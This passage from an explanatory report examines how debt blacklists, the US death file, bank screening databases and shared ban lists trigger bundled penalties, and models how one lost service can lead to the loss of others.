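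Ticket sellers and lenders apply many of these restrictions themselves. The court shares the debtor's name and national identity number, and the seller's system compares that number with the one the customer must provide to buy a ticket. Comparing the numbers avoids most false matches but does not correct an entry that the court made wrongly or forgot to remove.

A court can also issue the spending order against someone who is not on the list. This weakens the protection for debtors who cannot pay, since they may stay off the list but still be unable to fly. If the debtor is a company, the order also covers its legal representative, the person who formally acts for it, even if that person owes nothing.

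Entries for concealment, obstruction and similar conduct last two years, and the court can add one to three years in serious cases. An entry for refusing to pay despite having the means has no fixed term. The court must remove an entry within three working days once the debtor has paid, and it can remove one early if the debtor makes amends. It can also lift the travel restrictions for up to a month for an emergency such as medical treatment or a relative's funeral.

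According to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's state planning agency, Chinese courts had made 14.43 million entries by the end of June 2019. By then the system had blocked 26.82 million attempts to buy air tickets and 5.96 million attempts to buy high-speed rail tickets. These are running totals, and one person can account for many blocked attempts. Fewer people are on the list at any one time, about 8.5 million in late 2023.

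The number of new entries fell by about 23 per cent in 2024, to 2.46 million, the first decline in ten years according to the Supreme People's Court. Courts removed about 2.82 million entries that year. The court had told judges to separate debtors who could not pay from those who would not, so the fall does not necessarily mean that more people obeyed judgments.

China has no national citizen score that decides who may fly, though many people outside the country believe it does. They are confusing several things that share the label "social credit": government blacklists such as this one, local experiments in which cities gave residents points, and Sesame Credit, a commercial score from the payments company Ant Group. A defaulter loses the right to fly because a court made an entry about an unpaid judgment. To regain that right, the defaulter has to deal with that court, and better behaviour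 elsewhere will not help.

### Licences and passports in the United States

The US has no single register of debtors that triggers every penalty. Its child support system comes closest. A 1996 federal law requires each state to have procedures for suspending the driving, professional and recreational licences of parents who owe overdue support. States also report the debt to credit bureaus and send the larger cases to the federal government, which can withhold the parent's tax refund and passport. Unpaid court fines and federal taxes lead to a narrower range of penalties.

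| Penalty | Trigger | Exemptions | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence suspension for unpaid fines | Set by each state, often one missed deadline | Vary, and some states excuse people who cannot pay | Payment or an approved plan, often with a reinstatement fee |
| Licence suspension for child support | Set by each state, such as three months' arrears in Texas | Vary, and often cover parents who keep to a payment plan | Payment or an agreed plan |
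| Passport denial or revocation for child support | More than $2,500 | No general federal exemption for inability to pay | The state withdraws the case |
| Passport denial or revocation for tax debt | More than $66,000 in 2026, including penalties and interest | Approved payment plans, financial hardship, bankruptcy and identity theft, among others | Full payment or an approved arrangement |

The tax penalty applies only after the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has taken formal collection steps, such as filing a lien, a legal claim on the debtor's property. The IRS then certifies the debt to the State Department, which issues passports. Paying the balance down to $60,000 does not end the penalty, even though a new debt of that size would not trigger it. A parent who reduces child-support arrears to $2,000 may also remain penalized, because states decide when to withdraw a case and many wait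 for full payment.

For years the State Department used the child-support rule mainly to refuse parents who applied for a new passport or a renewal. In 2026 it moved to revoke passports that parents already held, starting with those who owed $100,000 or more and planning to extend this to everyone who owed more than $2,500. The legal threshold did not change, but parents could now lose a passport without applying for anything. The man whom California prosecutors wrongly linked to a $206,000 debt would have been well above both figures.

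California stopped suspending licences for unpaid traffic fines in 2017, and more than 20 states have now ended or limited the practice, including Montana, Virginia, Michigan, Nevada and New Mexico. These reforms generally leave suspensions for unpaid child support in place, because federal law requires every state to have them.

### Whether bundled penalties secure compliance

The argument for bundling penalties is that they put pressure on people who could comply but choose not to. A court cannot seize savings it cannot find, but a debtor who has hidden them may pay in order to be allowed to fly. Several penalties also affect more people than one does, since losing a licence means little to someone who never drives. Adding each extra penalty takes the state little more than another message between databases.

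Chinese officials offer the largest figures in support. They said that by June 2019 the pressure had made 4.37 million defaulters meet their obligations, equal to about 30 per cent of the entries made by then. The 4.37 million includes everyone who paid after being listed, whatever the reason. Some would have paid anyway, and others paid because courts had become better at finding and freezing bank accounts over the same period.

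To measure the effect, a researcher needs to know how many people would have paid without the penalties. Suppose 300 of 1,000 listed debtors pay within a year, as do 240 of 1,000 similar unlisted debtors. The list then accounts for 60 payments, not 300. The other 700 listed debtors have lost the services without paying.

The US passport rule provides better evidence for individual cases. When a parent ignores a debt for years, applies for a passport and pays in full within days of being refused, the refusal probably caused the payment. The federal child-support office credits the programme with collecting more than $600 million since 1998, an average of a little over $20 million a year. The national child-support system collects roughly $30 billion a year. States report the passport payments voluntarily, so the true amount may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to make up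 much of the total.

Refusing passports tends to affect parents who have some money, because people who apply for passports can often afford to travel. Suspending licences affects anyone who drives, including people who need the car to earn the money they owe. Success with passports therefore does not show that suspending licences works.

In *Fowler v. Benson* (2019), Michigan drivers argued that suspending the licence of someone who could not pay was irrational because it made payment less likely. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected the claim, holding that the state could rationally expect the threat of suspension to make people pay. The court did not have to find that the threat actually had this effect. Michigan's legislature later ended most of these suspensions from October 2021.

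The reforms have made it possible to test whether suspensions increase on-time payment, because some states ended them while others kept them. If the share of fines paid on time fell from 60 to 55 per cent in a state that ended suspensions, and from 60 to 57 per cent in a similar state that kept them, suspensions had probably raised that share by about two percentage points. Researchers could also test the effect of passport thresholds by comparing parents who owe $2,400 with parents who owe $2,600, although some parents may pay just enough to stay below the threshold.

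Neither test would show which penalty in a bundle produces the effect. If every listed person loses access to flights, loans and property deals on the same day, no comparison can separate the effects of each penalty. An agency that wants to know has to introduce the penalties at different times or in different places.

For Russia, the relevant outcome is whether more men report when summoned. Idite Lesom's figures don't measure this, because they count only men who tried to leave, not those who stayed and reported.

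### Choices in designing a bundle

A designer has to decide whether an entry triggers the penalties automatically. Automatic penalties treat similar cases alike and can end as quickly as they began, but they also turn a clerk's mistake into a ban, as the reservist found. Russia is more selective about private debt. Its exit bans for debtors are not automatic and depend on the type of debt, with a threshold of 10,000 roubles for child support, according to Российская газета's *Отпуск под угрозой* (2026).

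China requires the court president's signature, which allows for judgment, but the number of entries limits how much. Roughly 3,500 courts make 2.46 million entries a year, an average of about three per court each working day. A president could examine three files a day, but busy city courts have far more.

Designers also choose how closely each penalty relates to the breach. An exit ban on a man who has ignored a summons stops him from leaving to avoid service, whereas a ban on registering his car only adds pressure. China's ban on debtors staying in luxury hotels has some connection with an unpaid debt, because the money could go to the creditor. The connection is weaker when the ban covers a cheap flight to a job interview. Designers can ask whether each restriction prevents the breach or merely makes life harder, and whether it takes away something the person needs to comply. Suspending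 a courier's licence over an unpaid $400 fine doesn't prevent the breach, and it takes away the income the courier needs to pay.

Penalties without an end date put the most pressure on people who are refusing to comply, but they also leave wrong or forgotten entries in force. Russia's restrictions last until the man reports or proves an excuse, so someone who has settled abroad could remain under them for years. A two-year limit like China's reduces that risk but lets a stubborn debtor wait out the penalty. As a compromise, an entry could lapse unless the creditor or agency confirms every six months that the duty is still unmet.

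Congress linked the tax threshold to inflation, and it has risen from $50,000 to $66,000. The child-support threshold has stayed at $2,500 since 2006, when that sum bought what about $4,000 buys now. The rule therefore applies to smaller debts in real terms each year, without Congress voting to extend it.

Any system that collects money also needs a rule for people who cannot pay. On paper, China adds debtors to its list for refusing to pay only if they have the means to do so. The US tax rule excludes people whom the Internal Revenue Service has recorded as being in financial hardship, but they usually have to show their finances to get that status. Many state rules on fines suspend the licence first and leave the driver to prove poverty afterwards, so drivers who do not know about the exemption do not benefit from it.

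Finally, the designer must ensure that all the penalties end together. Lifting a Russian entry requires action by at least the border service, the interior ministry, the tax service and the property registry. If each of the four processed 98 per cent of cancellations on time, only about 92 per cent of cases (0.98⁴) would be fully cleared on time, and roughly one man in 13 would still face a restriction after the draft office had cleared him. The agencies could avoid most of these lingering restrictions by checking the central register at each transaction instead of relying on old copies.

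## How an entry spreads to other organisations

Russia's conscription law names the agencies that must act on a draft office's decision, but in the invented example, no law required the courier's insurer to cancel her cover. The insurer learned of the suspension from the licensing agency and decided for itself what to do. Entries on many lists spread this way, because other organisations buy the list, copy it or look people up in it, then use it for decisions its makers may never have considered.

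An organisation that uses another's list can keep its own copy or query the original each time. A copy may still contain an error that the list's owner has corrected. A live query picks up corrections at once, but also new errors. Nearly all the systems described here use simple lookups and fixed rules.

### The US death file

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US public pensions and disability benefits, records deaths so it can stop paying people who have died. Relatives, funeral homes, banks, states and other federal agencies send it reports, according to SSA's *Requesting SSA's Death Information*. SSA enters the date of death in the Numident, its master record of everyone with a Social Security number. It then compiles the deaths into a file, usually called the Death Master File, for other organisations.

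The file has two versions. Certain federal and state agencies receive the full version, which includes death records from the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration’s Death Data* explains that a December 2020 law also let SSA share the full version with Do Not Pay, a Treasury portal for checking federal payments. The public version leaves out the state records. SSA passes it to the Commerce Department's National Technical Information Service (NTIS), which sells it to buyers with a fraud-prevention interest or another legitimate business purpose.

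NTIS's *LADMF Raw Data Products* describes a base file of more than 90 million records, with weekly or monthly updates. American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* reports that about 230 companies and government agencies had access to the file in April 2025, including the three big credit bureaus. Banks use the file to decide when to close a customer's account, claim a debt from the estate or write the debt off.

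These buyers often need better evidence of a death than SSA does. *Social Security and the Death Master File*, a 2019 report by the independent federal Social Security Advisory Board, explains that SSA asks for proof, such as a death certificate, before it pays benefits to a survivor or stops someone's benefits because of a report from a neighbour or another agency. SSA records many other deaths without proof because it does not need it to run its own programmes.

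The most reliable death reports come from the states' electronic systems, which check the person's name and number against the Numident before accepting a report. Federal law keeps these state records out of the version of the file that banks and other private companies buy.

The sales terms are meant to compensate for this. MicroBilt's *Death Master File Subscribers Mandatory Requirements*, a reseller's copy of the terms, warns subscribers not to take adverse action against anyone without first verifying the death. Resellers must pass the warning on to their own customers. The Advisory Board found that some buyers ignore the rules.

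### Living people recorded as dead by mistake

SSA posted 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of them, or 0.22 per cent, were wrong, according to *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026), an audit by SSA's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. That is lower than the rate of about a third of 1 per cent that SSA reported in 2019, but the two rates may not be comparable, because in 2025 SSA also added dates of death to some three million old records of people who would have been over about 115. If the 5.6 million includes all of those, the error rate among the remaining reports was nearer 0.5 per cent.

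A typing error can attach a death to the wrong Social Security number, and a relative, bank or agency can send a false report. The Advisory Board gives the hypothetical case of Mary, a hospital patient. A clerk at Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, misreads her date of discharge as her date of death. Medicare's computer reports the death to SSA, which records it without proof and suspends her pension. SSA often cannot learn from such errors, because in 78 of the 175 cases that the auditors sampled, staff had not properly documented why they recorded or removed the death.

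Joyce Evans of Baltimore lost her house to foreclosure, her bank accounts and her Medicare benefits after SSA wrongly recorded her as dead, according to her lawyer. SSA had its own reason to stop her benefits, but lenders and banks made the decisions about her house and accounts.

How long such an error lasts at another organisation depends partly on how often that organisation receives updates. Suppose SSA wrongly records a death on 28 March and deletes it on 4 April. A bank with weekly updates should receive the deletion within about a week. A bank that receives updates on the first of each month would receive the death record on 1 April and the deletion on 1 May, so it could still treat the person as dead for almost four weeks after SSA corrected the error.

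### The immigrants added in April 2025

In April 2025 SSA deliberately put living people in the death file. On 7 April the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, sent SSA two memoranda about suspected terrorists and convicted criminals who were in the country illegally. She asked SSA to stop these people from using Social Security numbers to deal with banks, credit bureaus, employers and state agencies.

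Noem's department also supplied a list of immigrants whom the government had admitted under parole, a temporary permission to stay, and whose parole it had then revoked. The White House said there were about 6,300 names, but SSA later told the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025) that the exact number was 6,231. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* points out that many immigrants without permanent status hold Social Security numbers lawfully, because people with pending asylum claims or parole can apply for one along with permission to work.

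The fullest account of what happened inside SSA comes from Jeremiah Schofield, a senior executive who left in October 2025. Blumenthal and Warren (2026), two Democratic senators, published his disclosure. Schofield's office refused to enter the deaths, and the agency's lawyers advised that doing so without evidence would be illegal. Staff under the chief information officer then checked the list overnight and flagged about 40 records in which details such as the name and birth date did not match the Social Security number. Someone in that office entered 8 March 2025 as the date of death for the whole group. By the next morning, SSA's standard process had copied the entries to the death file.

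The White House said that the people on the list had FBI criminal records or were on the terrorist watchlist. The Washington Post reported that the list included a 13-year-old, and that SSA staff who checked some of the youngest people on it found no evidence of crimes. A White House spokesperson said the aim was to encourage immigrants to "self-deport" by removing a financial incentive to stay.

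Leland Dudek, then acting head of SSA, responded to legal concerns by replacing the word "death" in the file's name with "ineligible". CBS News' *Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants* reported that the new entries still contained false dates of death. A bank's program that closes accounts when it finds a date of death would still close the accounts of people with these entries.

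These entries were wrong, so SSA had to correct them. Within two weeks nearly three dozen people had gone to SSA offices, shown that they were alive and regained their status in its records, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. In early June SSA changed its records so that no one in the group was listed as dead.

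From 23 June, SSA instead added a special indicator to their records, which marks a number it may have issued properly to someone who no longer has immigration status. The New York Times reported that the system banks use to check Social Security numbers now listed the group as "unverified". This is closer to the truth than a date of death and leaves a bank more room to ask questions, but it can still lead the bank to refuse an account.

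The 2026 audit does not state whether the 12,504 incorrect death entries that SSA posted in 2025 include these people. If they do, the government deliberately created half of that year's known errors.

### The plan for 2.7 million people

According to Schofield, the Department of Homeland Security sent a second list in late April 2025, asking SSA to mark 2.7 million people as dead. Schofield and a colleague checked a random sample of 25. None were dead, and the vast majority were US citizens or lawful permanent residents. The sample is small but enough to reject the list, because if more than about 11 per cent of the people on it had been dead, a random 25 would have included at least one dead person 95 times in 100. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 2.4 million of them were alive.

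Schofield refused the request and, with colleagues, suggested using the special indicator instead, because it would not mark anyone as dead. In May another SSA executive called Jon Koval, who worked for the Department of Homeland Security and had earlier been at SSA with the cost-cutting team DOGE. Schofield, listening on speakerphone, heard Koval describe two likely results: people's lives would become so difficult that they would leave the country, or they would go to a Social Security office to prove they were alive and immigration officers would detain them.

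SSA says it never added the 2.7 million names, and Schofield knows of no evidence that it did so before October 2025. *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, reports that Koval did not respond to requests for comment. No other participant in the call has publicly confirmed what was said. Schofield gave the account in a sworn declaration, but had destroyed the relevant documents on leaving SSA, as the law required. SSA has confirmed the earlier group of 6,231, which shows that such an operation was technically possible.

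### Databases that banks consult

Banks also screen customers against databases that private organisations run. The table compares three of them with the death file.

| Database | Who creates an entry | Who receives it | How current it is | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death file | SSA, from reports by others | Banks, credit bureaus, government agencies | Weekly or monthly updates for buyers | Close accounts, refuse credit, stop payments |
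| ChexSystems (US) | A bank that closed an account | Banks considering a new customer | Query at application, with entries kept for five years | Refuse an account or offer a limited one |
| Cifas (UK) | A member that suspects fraud | Other members | Live searches, with most fraud entries kept for six years | Investigate, refuse or close |
| World-Check | Researchers at a private company | Banks, law firms, government agencies, employment screeners | Frequent updates, but some profiles have gone years without revision | Investigate, refuse or close |

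ChexSystems is a credit bureau for bank accounts. Suppose a customer leaves a $60 overdraft unpaid, and the bank closes her account and reports the closure. When she applies to a second bank, its computer queries ChexSystems, finds the entry and refuses her. The entry is accurate and belongs to her, but the first bank's decision about $60 now affects her at every bank that makes the same query. ChexSystems also sells a score that estimates how risky a new account would be, so some refusals are based on a statistical model rather than a rule about one entry. US credit reporting law covers the company, so consumers can obtain their files and dispute errors.

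Cifas is a not-for-profit organisation through which several hundred British banks, lenders, insurers and other bodies share evidence of fraud. Its members recorded more than 421,000 cases in 2024. An entry, usually called a marker, may mean that someone lied on a loan application or let a criminal move money through an account. The member that files it must have evidence strong enough to report the conduct to the police, but does not need a conviction. Other members are supposed to make their own inquiries before refusing a person with a marker. A bank that skips this step refuses the person based only on another member's suspicion. Complaints to the ombudsman have led banks to remove some markers.

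World-Check, which Thomson Reuters owned in 2016 and the London Stock Exchange Group owns now, covers a wider range of people and organisations. Allen reports in *World Check Database* that it had entries on about 2.7 million of them in 2016, including some 93,000 with a link to terrorism. It also lists politicians and senior officials, along with their relatives and close associates, because banks must take extra care over customers who might be laundering bribes. Someone can therefore be listed only because their mother is a member of parliament.

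Researchers and people who complained found that some entries relied on outdated information or on Islamophobic blogs, although Thomson Reuters said that it used authoritative public sources. One report wrongly linked London's Finsbury Park Mosque to terrorism years after new managers had taken over. The mosque sued, and in 2017 the company apologised and paid damages.

Under World-Check's terms, subscribers were not to end a relationship with a customer solely because of an entry, but they also could not tell the customer about it. A bank that obeyed both rules had to investigate the entry without asking the customer, who knew most about the facts. Allen, a media lawyer with an interest in such claims, argued that this made checking entries almost impossible.

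The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, reported that World-Check's clients included 49 of the world's 50 largest banks, more than 300 government agencies and HireRight, a firm that screens job applicants. The group warned that information could circulate between private and public lists. Companies compile profiles partly from government information, and the Department of Homeland Security used commercial databases to analyse people of interest, so an agency might mistake its own earlier suspicion for independent evidence. The ACLU did not document a case of this happening.

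### Why banks close accounts on weak evidence

A bank can face a large fine for keeping a criminal's account, but it loses little by closing an innocent person's. Suppose a program flags a customer who brings the bank $200 a year in profit. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the customer is a criminal whose account would lead to a $5 million penalty. The bank has three choices:

- Keeping the account without checking carries an expected penalty of $500.
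- Investigating takes an employee four hours and costs $300.
- Closing the account loses $200.

Closing the account is cheapest for the bank, although 9,999 of every 10,000 such customers are innocent. The bank would investigate a customer who brings in $5,000 a year, because it would lose more by closing that account. Its calculation leaves out the customer's losses, such as a missed rent payment or a delayed wage. If the bank had to pay $2,000 for each wrongful closure, closing the first customer's account would cost it about $2,200, and the $300 investigation would be cheapest.

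The figures are invented, but US law allows banks to reason this way. *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), a guide by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the relationship between a bank and its customers as mainly one of "contract and choice". Secrecy rules about reports of suspected crime may also prevent a bank from explaining its decision, so the customer cannot easily correct a misunderstanding.

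Regulators have started to act against some account closures. IBTimes UK's *Top US Banks Had Policies That Could Restrict Customers* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC found policies or practices at the nine largest that may have led them to restrict services because of customers' politics, religion or lawful business. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is now taking action against the banks, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026).

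For immigrants, the pressure on banks has gone the other way. *CFPB, Fincen guidance casts a pall over ITIN lending* (Volkova, June 2026) describes new federal guidance that calls for closer scrutiny of mortgage applicants who use an individual taxpayer number, which the tax agency issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The guidance could discourage banks from making these loans. In the calculation above, it raises both the cost of investigating and the feared penalty, so refusal becomes more attractive even if no rule requires it.

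### What account-closure complaints can show

In June 2026, Berry (2026) reported in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 US consumers had abruptly lost bank accounts in recent months. The figure probably counts people who complained to the CFPB, because a chart of those complaints accompanied the article. Experts thought banks were responding to the government's immigration policies. The guidance on taxpayer numbers makes that plausible, but it is still an inference because the public complaint data do not identify the people who complain.

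Nobody knows what share of closures the complaints represent. American Banker's *How big of a problem is debanking?* explains that US regulators do not make banks report how many accounts they close or why. It quotes one executive who guessed that there are ten closures for every complaint. At that ratio, 20,000 complaints would mean 200,000 closures, but the executive offered no data to support the ratio.

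The number of complaints can also change for reasons unrelated to closures. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). About 88 per cent of them concerned credit reporting. A rise in closure complaints may partly reflect people being more willing to complain. But the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, said in February that changes to the CFPB's complaint website were deterring people with legitimate grievances.

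Complaints are better evidence of how a closure feels to the customer than of the bank's motives. Staff of the Senate Banking Committee found hundreds in which people said that a bank had given them little or no explanation, which left them little basis for judging why it had acted. Insurance Journal's *Just 35 Complaints of Debanking Cite Political Bias Despite Trump Order* (2025) found only 35 that blamed politics or religion, none with proof. The OCC's later report does not contradict that finding, because a customer seldom sees the policy behind a closure. A policy is also not evidence of how many people lost accounts because of it.

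In August 2026 the CFPB announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of their complaints, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). The bureau argued that the descriptions were of little use, could mislead readers and harmed companies' reputations. Researchers had searched them for phrases such as "account closed", which they cannot do with unpublished descriptions. To measure the problem properly, regulators would need each bank to report its closures, the reason for each and how many it later reversed.

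### Sanctioned judges and the services they lost

During 2025 the United States put eight judges and three prosecutors of the International Criminal Court on its sanctions list, the same OFAC list that TransUnion used for its alerts. The court, based in The Hague, tries people for war crimes and similar offences. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, had helped approve an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Another, Kimberly Prost of Canada, had allowed an investigation that could have covered US personnel in Afghanistan.

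Guillou told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. He booked a hotel in France through Expedia, and a few hours later the company cancelled the reservation because of the sanctions. Prost told the Associated Press that she had lost her credit cards, that e-books she had bought disappeared from her device and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her.

The sanctions themselves required some of these refusals, because they generally forbid American companies to deal with a listed person. But the emergency powers law behind the sanctions exempts books and other information, so withdrawing the e-books was arguably over-compliance, which means refusing more than the sanctions require.

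European banks have more freedom. The US order does not directly require a Dutch or French bank to close a judge's euro account, and EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic payment account. Guillou said that some European banks closed sanctioned people's accounts anyway. The order allows the US government to sanction foreigners who provide services to a listed person, and a large bank cannot easily operate without access to dollar payments. The profit from one customer is negligible compared with that risk.

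The judges are the people named on the list and their entries are accurate, so only the US government can remove them. A European bank can still limit the damage by writing down which transactions carry a real sanctions risk and continuing to process the rest, such as rent paid in euros to a Dutch landlord. These reports come from a few prominent people, so they do not measure how common over-compliance is. A less prominent customer would probably find it harder to get a bank's lawyers to look at the question.

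### Sharing airline bans in the UK

In Britain, a passenger banned by one airline for being abusive can still book with another. In 2026 the government proposed to change this with a shared list of disruptive passengers. According to City AM's *UK law clears hurdle for airlines to ban unruly passengers from travelling*, airlines would report disruptive passengers to the government. When a listed person checked in with any participating airline, that airline would receive an alert and could refuse to carry them.

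There is a strong case for sharing entries on repeat offenders. A violent passenger endangers people in a confined space, and the crew of a second airline cannot know what happened on the first. The transport department said it wanted to crack down on people who "persistently cause disruption". City AM also cites a YouGov survey in which more than 5,000 British adults supported a government database of people banned from all flights. That figure does not show what share of the public agrees without the total number of people asked.

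As City AM describes the scheme, however, airlines would report passengers for being disruptive, with no mention of a second offence. Being drunk or abusive on an aircraft can be a crime, but a report from an airline is not a conviction. Crew members may disagree with a passenger about who started an argument, and one airline may ban people for conduct that another would forgive. At present, a passenger whom one airline bans unfairly can still fly with others, but a shared list might keep them off every convenient flight from their local airport.

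Each airline could still decide whether to carry a listed passenger, which offers some protection. But its incentives resemble a bank's. An airline that carries a listed passenger who then attacks someone will have to explain why it ignored the alert, while refusing an innocent passenger costs it one fare. Check-in staff also have little time to judge an incident on another airline's aircraft.

Cain, a lawyer quoted by City AM, said that data protection law allows such a list if there is enough public interest. Cain added that blacklists have led to raids and litigation, which may explain why airlines want the government's backing. In Britain's best-known case, the data protection regulator raided a firm called the Consulting Association in 2009 and found a secret file on more than 3,200 construction workers, many of them trade unionists. Over 40 building companies had been using it to decide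 whom to hire.

The airline list would have official involvement and a clearer purpose than that file. To keep it to persistent offenders, the government could require two separate incidents or a conviction before other airlines receive an alert, and set an expiry date for each entry. It could also tell passengers when an airline reports them. Otherwise some would find out only at check-in, after paying for the flight and a hotel.

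## How one loss leads to another

Each of the courier's later losses happened because the one before had left her with less money, less freedom to travel or a worse record. No law imposed the losses together. If the later losses also make the first one harder to reverse, the chain becomes a feedback loop.

### The links in the loop

Someone who loses a driving licence may also lose their job, because they can't get to work or because they drive for a living. If their wages stop, the rent, the loan payments and the original fine are still due, and they have to choose which to leave unpaid.

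After some months a creditor may hand an unpaid bill to a collection agency, which may report it to a credit bureau. The debt then lowers the person's credit score, which a statistical model calculates from the bureau's file. Lenders rely on the score, and many landlords and some employers read the credit report it is based on. Someone who is then refused a car loan will find it even harder to get to work.

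These losses can also leave a person less able to challenge the decision that caused them. A driver who contests a suspension may have to pay a fee, miss a day's work and travel to a courthouse, so a wrong suspension can last longest for someone who has already lost a job because of it.

### A model of three services

A small model with invented figures shows how much these links could matter. Suppose a woman has a driving licence, a bank account and car insurance. She loses each one she has at a rate of 1 per cent a month, and regains each one she lacks at 20 per cent a month. If the three are independent, she lacks each one for 0.01/(0.01 + 0.20), or 1/21, of the time, and all three at once for (1/21)³, or about 0.01 per cent, of the time.

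We now assume that losses compound in two ways. Once she has lost any service, the loss rate of each remaining service rises to 10 per cent. Once she has lost two or more, the restoration rate of each lost service halves to 10 per cent. The number of services she has lost then follows a birth-death process, a model in which a count rises or falls by one at a time.

| Services lost | Monthly rate of losing one more | Monthly rate of regaining one |
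|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 × 1% = 3% | none to regain |
| 1 | 2 × 10% = 20% | 1 × 20% = 20% |
| 2 | 1 × 10% = 10% | 2 × 10% = 20% |
| 3 | none to lose | 3 × 10% = 30% |

Over a long period she moves from no losses to one as often as she moves back, and the same holds at each later step. Let P₀ be the share of time she spends with nothing lost, P₁ the share with one service lost, and so on. Then:

- P₁ = (3/20) × P₀ = 0.15 P₀
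- P₂ = (20/20) × P₁ = 0.15 P₀
- P₃ = (10/30) × P₂ = 0.05 P₀

The four shares add up to 1, so 1.35 P₀ = 1. She has all three services about 74 per cent of the time and none of them for 0.05/1.35 of it, about 3.7 per cent. That is roughly 340 times what it would be if the losses were independent.

Most of the increase comes from the higher loss rate, as changing one assumption at a time makes clear.

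| Assumptions | Share of time without all three |
|---|---|
| Independent losses | 0.01% |
| Slower restoration only | 0.04% |
| Higher loss rate only | 1.0% |
| Both | 3.7% |

After her first loss, she needs two more to lack all three services. Each is now ten times as likely, which multiplies the share of time she lacks all three by about 100. Slower restoration halves the rate at which she regains services at two steps, which multiplies that share by about four. The result is therefore very sensitive to the 10 per cent loss rate. If a first loss raised the rate for the other services only to 2 per cent, she would lack all three for about 0.17 per cent of the time, even with slower restoration.

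Compounding also lengthens recovery from a single loss. After losing one service, she takes about 12 months on average to have all three again, compared with about five months when losses are independent.

Researchers cannot tell whether losses compound by counting the people who have lost everything. Suppose that no loss affects any other, but 30 per cent of people have unstable lives and lose each service at a rate of 20 per cent a month. Each of them lacks any given service half the time and all three an eighth of the time. At any moment, about 3.8 per cent of the whole population then lacks all three, almost the same as in the compounding model. To find out whether losses compound, researchers have to compare similar people, only some of whom suffered the first loss.

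### From a licence to a job

Campaigners most often quote figures from a 2006 New Jersey state task force report, for which Jon Carnegie of Rutgers University surveyed drivers with a history of suspension. About 42 per cent said they had lost a job when they lost their licence. Of those, 45 per cent could not find another, and 88 per cent of those who found one earned less. The survey relied on people's own accounts and had no comparison group of similar drivers who kept their licences. It also covered suspensions for reasons other than debt, and an offence such as drunk driving can get someone fired even without a suspension.

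More recent interviews show how a suspension can end a job. For *Suspending Driver's Licenses due to Outstanding Traffic Citations Increases Financial Stress* (2025), Gassman-Pines, Jones and colleagues interviewed 39 people in Durham, North Carolina, who had lost their licences because they could not afford to pay traffic tickets. One was a hospital valet who could no longer park patients' cars. Others could not reach better-paid jobs outside the city. Driving with a suspended licence is a crime in North Carolina, and one person lost a job after an employer obtained a driving record that listed traffic offences. Everyone in the study had lost a licence, so the interviews cannot show how often a suspension leads to job loss.

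Several large estimates of lost earnings rest on weaker evidence than their precision implies. *Estimating the Earnings Loss Associated With a Criminal Record and Suspended Driver's License* puts the loss at $12,700 a year for each suspension, but this is an association, and people who cannot pay a fine often earned less to begin with. The UNC School of Government estimated that revoking licences in North Carolina had cost drivers between $4.6 billion and $6.3 billion in earnings, even using a wage below the state median. That total depends on the assumptions that 9 to 12 per cent of working drivers lost their jobs and that the others earned 24 to 43 per cent less.

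The Cleveland Fed (2024), a regional branch of the US central bank, acknowledged that the effect in Ohio was very hard to estimate from the available data. In the scenario it offered instead, the state could lose more than 830,000 people from its labour force if half of those with debt-related suspensions obeyed them and stopped driving. That figure is an upper limit, because many people would find a lift, take a bus or work from home.

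Changes in state law allow a better test. Apel and Chien (2025), in *Impact of Debt-Based License Suspension Reform on Statewide Employment*, rated the scope of 24 reforms from 2016 to 2023 and used monthly household surveys to compare employment in states that changed their laws with that in other states. Limited reforms had no significant effect. The employment rate rose by about 1.3 percentage points after comprehensive reforms, and the gain grew over two and a half years. Gains were larger in states that restored licences automatically or retroactively than in those where drivers had to apply.

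The 1.3-point gain in employment is large enough to call for caution. In 2019, around 11 million Americans, roughly 4 per cent of adults, had licences suspended because of court debt. In a state with that share, about a third of all suspended drivers would have to move into work to produce the gain, and many already have jobs. Apel and Chien also relied partly on advocates and people who had lost licences to rate the reforms. Their working paper supports a link between licences and jobs, but the true effect may be smaller.

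### Suspensions that produce new fines

A suspension can also lead to another fine. In 2003 Michigan and Texas began charging drivers convicted of certain offences extra fees. *The Impact of Financial Sanctions* (Finlay, Gross and colleagues, 2022) puts these at $300 to $6,000 per driver. Drivers who did not pay within 60 days in Michigan or 30 days in Texas lost their licences, and driving with a suspended licence triggered the fee again. In 2007 Michigan charged more than 137,000 drivers for that offence, 44 per cent more than in 2005. By 2013 about 1.3 million Texas drivers had invalid licences because of unpaid fees. Both states later abolished the fees and together cancelled about $3 billion of debt.

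Even so, the fees had no detectable effect on average earnings. In *The Impact of Criminal Financial Sanctions* (2023), Finlay, Gross and colleagues studied nine increases in fines and fees across five states, including these two programmes. They compared people convicted just before each increase with those convicted just after. In Florida, for example, someone convicted of a misdemeanour on 30 June 2004 avoided a $65 fee that someone convicted a day later had to pay. The increases changed average annual earnings over the following ten years by somewhere between a loss of $347 and a gain of $168. Survey answers on housing costs and on driving to work did not change significantly either.

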